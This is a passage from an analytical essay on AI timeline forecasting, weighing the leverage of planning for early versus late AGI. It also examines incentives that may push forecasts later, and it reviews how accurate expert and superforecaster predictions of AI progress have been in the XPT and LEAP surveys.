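In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor (not the Jessica Taylor of "The AI Timelines Scam") argue against treating early scenarios as the obvious priority. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and deliberately leave aside how likely each is.

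They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI systems seizing control from people. But a later date gives the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. They estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future goes well afterwards. MacAskill and Taylor roughly estimate that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if the change came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early leap makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. At 50%, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk by more than 1.5 points there. MacAskill and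 Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once could do this. They doubt that funders could, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with so little time to train people or start new projects.

| Kind of work | Scenario with the most leverage, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Research or policy work against takeover, by experienced people | Closer to 2027 |
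| Funding work against takeover | Closer to 2035 |
| Improving the future if no takeover happens, such as by preventing coups | 2045 |

Forethought describes the note as rough and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have changed which date came out best. The difference between researchers and funders rests on simpler reasoning and bears directly on the accusation of bias. Leverage explains well why an experienced researcher would work only on urgent projects, but it is a weaker explanation for why a large foundation would fund only urgent projects. If the funder in the example gave both scenarios equal leverage, she should spend only 20% of her budget on early AGI.

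Toby Ord also argues for what he calls broad timelines in a 2026 essay. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his credible range runs from three to a hundred years away. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. They may neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

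One reader agreed with Ord about broad forecasts but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Besides the usual leverage arguments, the reader claimed that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. But much of their disagreement about what to do comes from their different forecasts. The reader thought AI research was as likely as not to be fully automated within five years, while Ord gave transformative AI a one in five chance in that time. With the leverage in the example, a 50% chance would justify putting 86% of one's effort into the early scenario, compared with 60% at Ord's estimate.

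### Believing it and hesitating to act

Jack Clark of Anthropic, by contrast, believed in short timelines but hesitated to plan for them. In March 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, but that he worried about supporting policies that made sense only if he was right. Until then he had favoured measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040, such as independent testing organisations and better monitoring of the economy. He thought those measures would almost certainly be inadequate if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

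The stronger measures he considered would be serious mistakes if AI took longer. Extreme security at AI companies would make their employees' lives miserable and slow progress. Requiring tests before release could provoke the kind of opposition that a California safety bill met in 2024. Publicly demonstrating how people might misuse AI could persuade politicians, but if the harm never came, they might ignore the next warning.

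A policy of this kind is worth adopting if

$$p \times \text{benefit if AI comes early} > (1-p) \times \text{cost if it doesn't}$$

The benefit has to be only two-thirds of the cost if the probability is 60%, but more than twice the cost if it is 30%. Clark thought powerful AI was likely by January 2029, but said only that the people predicting it for late 2026 or 2027 "might be right". His hesitation is therefore consistent with his forecast. It was also convenient for his employer, Anthropic, because compulsory tests and stricter security would cost it money.

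Clark's timeline was shorter than the policies he had supported suggested. In the essay, he also worried about looking like Chicken Little, which is some evidence against Sacks's charge, made seven months later, that Anthropic was pursuing a strategy of fear-mongering.

### How a plan can become a belief

The share of effort spent on early AGI is easy to mistake for the probability of early AGI. Suppose a newcomer sees the field spending 60% of its effort on early AGI and takes 60% as the probability. She has heard that work on early scenarios has more leverage, so she multiplies 0.6 by 3 and 0.4 by 0.5, and spends 90% of her own effort on the early scenario. If the next recruit takes that 90% as a forecast and does the same, he will spend 98%. Each of them has counted leverage that the previous figure already included, even though nobody lied or wanted a particular answer.

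Repeating that timelines are short makes it easier to plan for short timelines without believing in them. In the 2019 debate over Jessica Taylor's essay, one participant complained that people often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", and that most of those people weren't making ten-year plans either. The phrase doesn't specify how likely short timelines are. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose slow projects funders rejected on the grounds that timelines are short, points out that a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years should lead to different decisions from a 40% chance. A project that is useful only if AGI takes longer than 20 years keeps 10% of its value in the first case and 60% in the second.

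Ord himself seems to have made a similar mistake, planning as though early AI were much more likely than he believed. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought the critical moment was too close for him to write another. He later worked out that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that on his own forecast a new one would have an 80% chance of being in time.

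Career choices could make such a habit harder to break. Cotton-Barratt thought it hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that would very likely look wasted afterwards, and he expected this to keep people away from early scenarios. But someone who has already given up a doctorate to prepare for AGI by 2030 has a motive to raise her estimate of its probability, because the sacrifice is easier to live with if early AGI was likely. Raising it for that reason would be motivated reasoning, even though her original decision was sound. Nobody seems to have tested whether people do this.

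Estimates collected at the Future of Humanity Institute gave earlier dates for human-level AI in 2017 than in 2015. The median estimate that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 implied at most an 18% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. In Ord's 2017 poll, six of the eight medians were 2035 or earlier. Two years of thinking about why early scenarios deserved attention may have made those scenarios seem more likely. But AI also beat a world champion at Go in 2016, which many researchers had expected to take longer, and the two sets of answers may have come from different people. Also, at least one of the 2015 estimates already made early AI more likely than late.

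A scenario can also keep its original date after a writer's forecast has changed. A co-author of *AI 2027* explained in the discussion of Ord's essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began the scenario. By the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and would have taken a lot of work to change. The writers said on their website that the scenario wasn't a confident prediction, but Ord notes that many news outlets reported it as one.

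### Publishing both numbers

Forecasters could prevent much of this confusion by stating both their probability and their planning weight. The funder in the example would write that she gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and spends 60% of her budget on that scenario because she thinks early work has six times the leverage. Readers could then compare her probability with other people's, check it in 2035, and dispute the leverage separately. Another participant in the 2019 debate similarly recommended estimating how likely each outcome is before considering how good or bad it would be.

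Publishing both also lets others check whether the funder is spending out of habit. If her probability fell from 20% to 10% and her leverage stayed the same, the early scenario's share of her budget should fall from 60% to 40%. If she kept spending 60%, she would have to explain why early work had become more valuable, or admit that the forecast wasn't guiding her plans.

The practice does harm if Yudkowsky is right that a 10% estimate from a respectable organisation reassures people who ought to be alarmed. In Ord's experience, audiences often appreciate an admission of uncertainty. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording presents an early date as a serious possibility without presenting it as the most likely one, but policymakers would still need an explanation of why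 the early case deserves more preparation than its probability suggests.

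## Which incentives push forecasters toward longer timelines?

Scott Alexander's main complaint about "The AI Timelines Scam" was that Jessica Taylor examined the motives for predicting short timelines but barely considered those for predicting long ones. A professor who predicts AGI within ten years can lose the respect of colleagues, and an investor may face fewer regulations if politicians think AGI is far away. The claim that these motives lengthen forecasts needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that shares or grants shorten them.

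### Looking respectable

One commenter on Taylor's essay argued in 2019 that AI researchers as a group had no bias toward short timelines. The commenter said that long timelines were the dominant view, and that researchers thought them more scientific and associated short ones with hype. Many feared that the field would lose its credibility and funding if the excitement collapsed, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders cut their spending on AI.

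As examples, the commenter linked to statements by the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that AGI was far off. In one linked news report, from December 2018, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both said AGI was nowhere close. But these statements don't show that a wish to look respectable produced the long timelines, because the AI of 2018 gave people good reasons to hold them.

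Some of these people have since changed their minds. By 2025 Hassabis was telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). In late 2026 Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act on AI (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). If worry about their reputations had held them back, it didn't do so permanently, though short timelines had also become more respectable by then.

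Direct evidence of this pressure is hard to find because admitting to it is risky. Another participant in the 2019 discussion gave the example of a student who hides unpopular opinions because she hopes to become a government policy analyst. Saying under her own name that she is hiding her views on a subject would alone give a future employer a reason to worry.

Reputation also depends on when a forecast can be checked. If someone predicts AGI by 2030 and it hasn't arrived, critics can point out the error that year. A professor who is 40 now and predicts 2060 will be 74 before critics can show that AGI failed to arrive on time. If AGI arrives in 2030, he will be proven wrong sooner, but so will most of his colleagues.

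Suppose a false alarm would damage a forecaster's reputation $k$ times as much as failing to see AGI coming. If she gives AGI by 2035 a probability of $p$ and has to say either "soon" or "not soon", then "soon" is the safer answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

For a professor with a $k$ of 3, saying "soon" is safer than saying "not soon" only if she puts the probability above 75%. A campaigner's supporters might forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed warning. If his $k$ is one-third, "soon" is safer for him at any probability above 25%. If both privately believe the probability is 50%, she will say "not soon" and he will say "soon". These values of $k$ are invented, but they show how two people with the same belief can make opposite statements. If both published their 50% estimate instead, their statements would match.

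Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* would sacrifice credibility when 2027 came. One of the scenario's writers, who had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while, replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had complained before publication. Critics also notice when forecasters change their dates. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that Metaculus's date for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and comments, "The can is kicked." It accepts that such a revision isn't inherently wrong, but forecasters can avoid such remarks by starting with a later date or giving none.

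### Keeping short timelines secret

The hosts of the confidential 2018 talk, who were close to Open Philanthropy, kept quiet about short timelines because they feared that discussing them would draw others into AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. The commenter who described the talk thought this secrecy had greatly influenced how Open Philanthropy presented its beliefs at the time.

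This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, and the commenter couldn't name the hosts or give details. It is still the clearest account of anyone concealing a short timeline. The motive affected what the hosts said in public, but nothing in the account suggests it changed what they believed.

Secrecy could also bias the public debate toward longer timelines. Taylor said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. One reader suspected that people who did find them convincing had a reason to stay silent. The reader compared them to a biological weapons expert reading an article that says such weapons are very hard to make. She can't refute it without explaining how to make them, so the public hears only the reassuring side. But outsiders can't check this explanation, and someone with weak arguments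 could give the same reason for not sharing them.

Silence doesn't always keep a secret either. Another participant recalled that the official claim that the US Space Shuttle would save money was obviously implausible. The Soviet Union concluded that the Americans must have a hidden use for it and built a copy. A funder that spends heavily on AI safety but refuses to discuss timelines might prompt similar guesses.

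Lab employees may feel a related pressure. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post from October 2026, claims that company culture, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current staff from talking about the risk of human extinction, especially at Anthropic. The blogger argues that companies wouldn't silence their staff about this risk if they were using it for marketing. That is a fair point against Sacks's accusation, but an employee who can't talk about extinction may still be free to say that AGI is coming in 2028.

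### Avoiding regulation

Strict new laws are easier to oppose if AGI is decades away. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes Sacks's reasons. The leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another, which he thought wouldn't happen if one were rapidly improving itself. People also still had to give the models detailed instructions and check their work.

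Sacks's observation about competition is evidence against a single company pulling far ahead, though he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since several companies could reach it within months of one another. His financial interest had also shrunk, because his investment firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he became an adviser.

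Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further that month, declaring the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI had given that name to a cheap, fast model, and could instead have used it for an experimental model that had won gold in a mathematics olympiad. A forecaster who moved to a later date because of GPT-5 but ignored the olympiad result would be updating asymmetrically, which would be a warning sign in people with short timelines too. Krishnan didn't give his probabilities from before and after the release, so nobody can check whether he did this.

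Company leaders talked less about AGI that summer too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he later called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but he soon urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation and that it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

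Tegmark's theory is plausible, because investors and legislators reward different messages. But he offered no private statement from Altman to compare with the public ones, and embarrassment over GPT-5 would also explain the change. Altman also stopped using a word without giving a later date, so he may still have expected the technology just as soon.

There is good evidence that some technology investors and AI executives want light regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded one of the largest venture capital firms, argue in their manifesto *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policies are the greatest threat to technology start-ups. Their firm, along with the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, provided more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles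 as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

However, someone can oppose regulation without predicting that AGI is far away. A popular argument against regulation is that America must beat China to advanced AI, which sounds more urgent if advanced AI is coming soon. The most useful message for an investor to promote may be that AI is powerful, near and safe.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said something close to that. In January 2026 he said he saw no researchers with any reasonable ability to create "god AI", meaning AI with a supreme understanding of everything from human language to proteins and physics. He also said that stories about the end of the world were unhelpful to industry and governments (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*), and suggested that rivals who asked for heavy regulation were acting from self-interest (Çelebi (2026), *Nvidia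 CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives*). In May he called warnings of an existential threat "ridiculous" (Ma (2026), *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

Yet Huang also announced in March that AGI is already here, defining it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He said so again in September, after OpenAI released a model trained on Nvidia's chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say this. Huang's statements are consistent because he sets a low bar for AGI and a very high one for god AI. Both bars suit a company that wants customers to buy more chips and governments to leave it alone. If Huang meant to raise Nvidia's share price, he didn't succeed, as the shares fell 2% on the next day of trading.

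Not all companies try to make AI look ordinary. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it.

### Microsoft's reasons to want AGI later

Microsoft had an unusually specific financial interest in AGI arriving late, because its licence to OpenAI's technology didn't originally cover AGI. Under the revised contract of October 2025, OpenAI also had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had been achieved (Microsoft (2025)).

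Satya Nadella's dismissal of companies' self-declared AGI milestones is the best evidence that this interest affected anyone's statements. But in March 2023, when Microsoft already had the licence, its own researchers claimed in a paper that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. A company determined to make AGI look distant would have been unlikely to release that paper.

The contract may have affected OpenAI's research more directly. Goldman mentions a *Wired* report of an internal argument over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. That would be a rare case of a contract influencing what researchers told the public about progress, although it was in OpenAI's interest to be free to declare AGI early.

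In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. If the clause had shaped what Microsoft's executives said about AGI, their willingness to call it near should have increased more after April than that of executives at companies without such a clause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

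### Careers built on scepticism

A well-known critic of AI hype could lose standing if AGI came soon. Gary Marcus, for example, had predicted for years that progress would level off, according to *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He has reminded people that he made his criticisms of deep learning first, in 2001 and 2012, so he cares about getting credit for them.

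Marcus was sceptical of deep learning before that view made him famous, which counts against the idea that fame made him a sceptic. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo had a short timeline before he held OpenAI shares. Marcus's scepticism about deep learning also doesn't commit him to a long timeline. A researcher whom Taylor had quoted as one of his critics said that Marcus tended to speak "rosily of nearish-term AGI".

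Marcus has made part of his case easier to check by publishing a test in advance, as an honest sceptic should. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things an AI would have to do to count as AGI, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Few people could write that screenplay, and anyone using a bar that high will tend to forecast later dates, even without bias.

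Institutions can also depend on scepticism about near-term AGI. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that the promise of AGI just over the horizon is "tilting the scales" in debates about those effects. It says AI companies constantly claim that AGI is months or weeks away. Most of the predictions Goldman collected were for years away, so AI Now's description makes the companies easier to dismiss. Another group works on making AI systems more reliable or less racist, and competes for money and attention with researchers who work on extinction risk. Both groups have a reason to play down AGI, but people who thought it was far away would also choose to work on present harms.

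The earlier calculation about interested speakers also applies to sceptics. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and a professional sceptic says "not soon" 95% of the time if AGI won't arrive by then and 60% of the time if it will. When the sceptic says "not soon", the listener should lower his estimate to about 21%, compared with 10% if the speaker had no stake. If the sceptic says "soon", he should raise it to about 77%. As before, the 60% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for Marcus or for an Anthropic engineer.

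Bond investors are a rough comparison group, because they lose money if they are wrong in either direction. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors believed AI executives who talk of growth of 5 or 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by only three to four points since 2021, and he thinks spending on data centres explains some of that. Two other economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term yields on US government bonds have on average fallen after major model releases. So people whose careers aren't built on scepticism can also doubt that AI will transform the economy soon, although AGI could arrive well before it affected growth.

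Experts may also resist the idea that a machine could soon do their work, because their skills would lose value. The computational physicists who laughed at the suggestion are the closest to a documented case, but they may have laughed because they knew how hard their jobs are. Owners of software companies have a similar interest, because investors have been selling their shares for fear that customers will use AI to write their own programs.

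### The comfort of a later date

People who think AGI would be dangerous have a reason to hope it is far away, and people who like their lives as they are may hope the same of any major upheaval. Kunda's caffeine experiment is the best evidence that such hopes can affect judgement.

Something similar may happen with AI, but nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could give all participants the same evidence that AGI is near, then tell half of them that it would probably cure diseases and the other half that it would probably put them out of work. If the second group found the evidence about timing less convincing, what they find comforting would be affecting their forecasts. Kokotajlo's relief when his timelines lengthened shows that a forecaster can want AGI to arrive later, but his forecasts remained short.

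### Do the pressures cancel out?

The table compares the pressures toward later dates with the main ones toward earlier dates.

| Pressure | Who feels it | Effect on dates | Evidence that it changes forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking respectable | Academic researchers, especially before ChatGPT | Later | A commenter's account and public statements with other explanations |
| Fear of starting a race | People close to Open Philanthropy in 2018 | Later or no date in public, unchanged in private | One person's memory of a private talk |
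| Avoiding regulation | Investors and AI companies | Later, or "already here and harmless" | Clear political interest, but no private forecasts to compare |
| Contract terms | Microsoft, until April 2026 | Later | Clear financial interest, but mixed statements |
| Career in scepticism | Prominent critics and people who work on present harms | Later | None beyond the motive, and Marcus held his view first |
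| Threatened skills | Experts in other fields | Later | One anecdote |
| Comfort | Almost anyone | Later | An experiment about caffeine |
| Grants and donations | Safety researchers | Earlier | Arguments about incentives, but no before-and-after test |
| Shares | Lab employees | Earlier | Optimism in Google's betting markets, which didn't clearly depend on shares |
| Fitting in | Safety researchers and their friends | Usually earlier | Personal testimony |

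The evidence for bias in either direction is poor. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that, because AI could bring both great harm and great benefits, there was no compelling reason to think either side of the debate was much more prone to denial. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that the pressures toward longer and shorter timelines are equally strong.

If incentives pushed one group toward shorter timelines and another equally far toward longer ones, each group's forecasts would still be biased. Suppose everyone's honest forecast is 2040, but incentives move lab employees' dates five years earlier and professors' dates five years later. The average of the two groups is still 2040, but someone who asks only lab employees will hear 2035, and a journalist who quotes three lab employees for every professor will report an average of about 2037. The ten-year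 gap would look like a disagreement about the evidence, even though incentives caused all of it.

The same person can also face both pressures. Brockman owns part of OpenAI, which gives him a reason to want investors to expect rapid progress, and he has helped fund a campaign against regulation. Someone in his position could stress speed to investors and safety to politicians rather than settle on a date in between, and their private forecast might match neither message.

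The balance of incentives has probably changed over time. If researchers hid short timelines in 2018 because they sounded foolish, some of the later shift toward earlier dates may reflect people feeling free to say what they already thought. That can't easily explain the sharp drop in the median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys between 2022 and 2023, because respondents didn't have to give their names and so had less reason to hide their views.

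## How accurate have these groups' forecasts been?

If incentives are shortening people's timelines, forecasters with a stake should predict AI advances too early more often than forecasters without one. Nobody can check forecasts of AGI this way yet, but many forecasts of smaller advances can now be checked. The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict better. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out.

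### Who competed in the XPT

The XPT forecasting tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to check a forecast, so on long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. That probably gave forecasters some reason to stay near the conventional answer.

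The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, but few of the AI specialists answered the questions about timelines. Only nine gave a date for advanced AI, and only five estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by a given year that AGI existed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

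Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, the community whose forecasts critics distrust. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower. According to another comment, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

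The AI experts' median forecast for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a tough two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views on the long-run threats in four months of discussion.

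### The AI questions that came due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI performance on standard tests, or benchmarks: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects), QuALITY (understanding of long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

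| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the accusation of bias were right, the group with more ties to the safety community should have overestimated it.

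It's less clear how much credit the experts deserve. They gave each outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results depended heavily on language models improving faster than people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about two to four. The true figure is probably closer to that than to 65.

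The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

### The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen.

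Climate technology is the most useful comparison, because progress there was slower than forecasters expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

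Experts therefore predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but the pattern suggests that specialists in general may expect their own field to advance quickly, and that the AI experts were more accurate because theirs happened to do so. The pattern is also consistent with people specializing in technologies they already find promising.

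The results also don't show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between those estimates and participants' accuracy on the resolved questions. When the tournament ended, the evidence had seemed to favour the sceptics, because the participants who were best at predicting one another's views had given lower estimates of catastrophe.

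Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the Forecasting Research Institute. A finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress suits a funder that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk. But the funder also awarded its $75,000 prize to the tournament's first results, which challenged its views. Funding can't change who won an olympiad medal or what probabilities people had already written down, but it could influence which questions the institute asks.

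### LEAP and the missing industry bias

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP is a better test of whether money affects forecasts because it separates people who work in the AI industry from academics and policy staff.

The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than economists or computer scientists. They should have if financial interests strongly shortened timelines.

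However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave dates five years earlier than the other 56, the industry average would shift by only 1.3 years, which would be hard to detect among people who disagree by decades. The result counts against an industry-wide bias, but it doesn't rule out one among people with large shareholdings at the leading labs.

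LEAP's forecasts of near-term progress have mostly been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The forecast was much too low, but the percentages, which suggest five years of progress in a few weeks, overstate the advance. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than that combined total.

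AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

A third example is forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Experts expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

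In the same survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also earlier, at 2047 compared with 2050. AGI here meant AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. The definitions and participants differ, but a group with no obvious stake in short timelines no longer expects AGI later than the experts do. If short timelines were mainly a product of the experts' interests, the superforecasters' dates should still be later.

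The LEAP experts also expect AGI later than their dates suggest, because the dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057.

### The question about three futures

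One of LEAP's best-known results needed correcting. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outcompete any human software engineer. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

But the question asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, which isn't necessarily the same as the scenario's probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 40% chance that almost no one does. The most likely vote for "rapid" is 100%, but the expected vote is about 60%. She could reasonably give either number, so a reader can't recover her probability from her answer.

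Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed its report. The report now says the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The same critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI does roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, and the survey offered no option for slower progress. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. They could, but calling that much progress "slow" could make respondents think of faster progress as normal. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many experts take AGI by 2030 seriously. The forecasts of test scores don't have this flaw.

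### Forecasts with a name on them

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three friends who advised Karnofsky on AI in 2016, paid professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for the following years. They expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. According to Sarma and colleagues, the exercise showed that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The forecasters were too cautious about language and mathematics, but in the first year AI improved more slowly than they predicted at recognising images altered to fool it.

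In late 2021, two safety researchers estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Yudkowsky, who was more worried about sudden progress, came closer. But his figure was only a minimum and was well below 50%, so the result also surprised people known for alarming forecasts.

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The *AI 2027* website credits him with anticipating AI that reasons in steps, $100 million training runs and US limits on AI chip exports. Kokotajlo helped write that scenario, so this list of successes isn't independent. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories much more sharply than they have. He predicted that AI would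 match the best human players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing it at a strong human level in 2022. His record is impressive because he described many developments before most people took them seriously. But the forecast ends in 2026, before AGI arrives, so it can't confirm his date for AGI.

*AI 2027* made more measurable claims, but it predicted faster progress than occurred. Its writers graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later put the figure closer to 75%.

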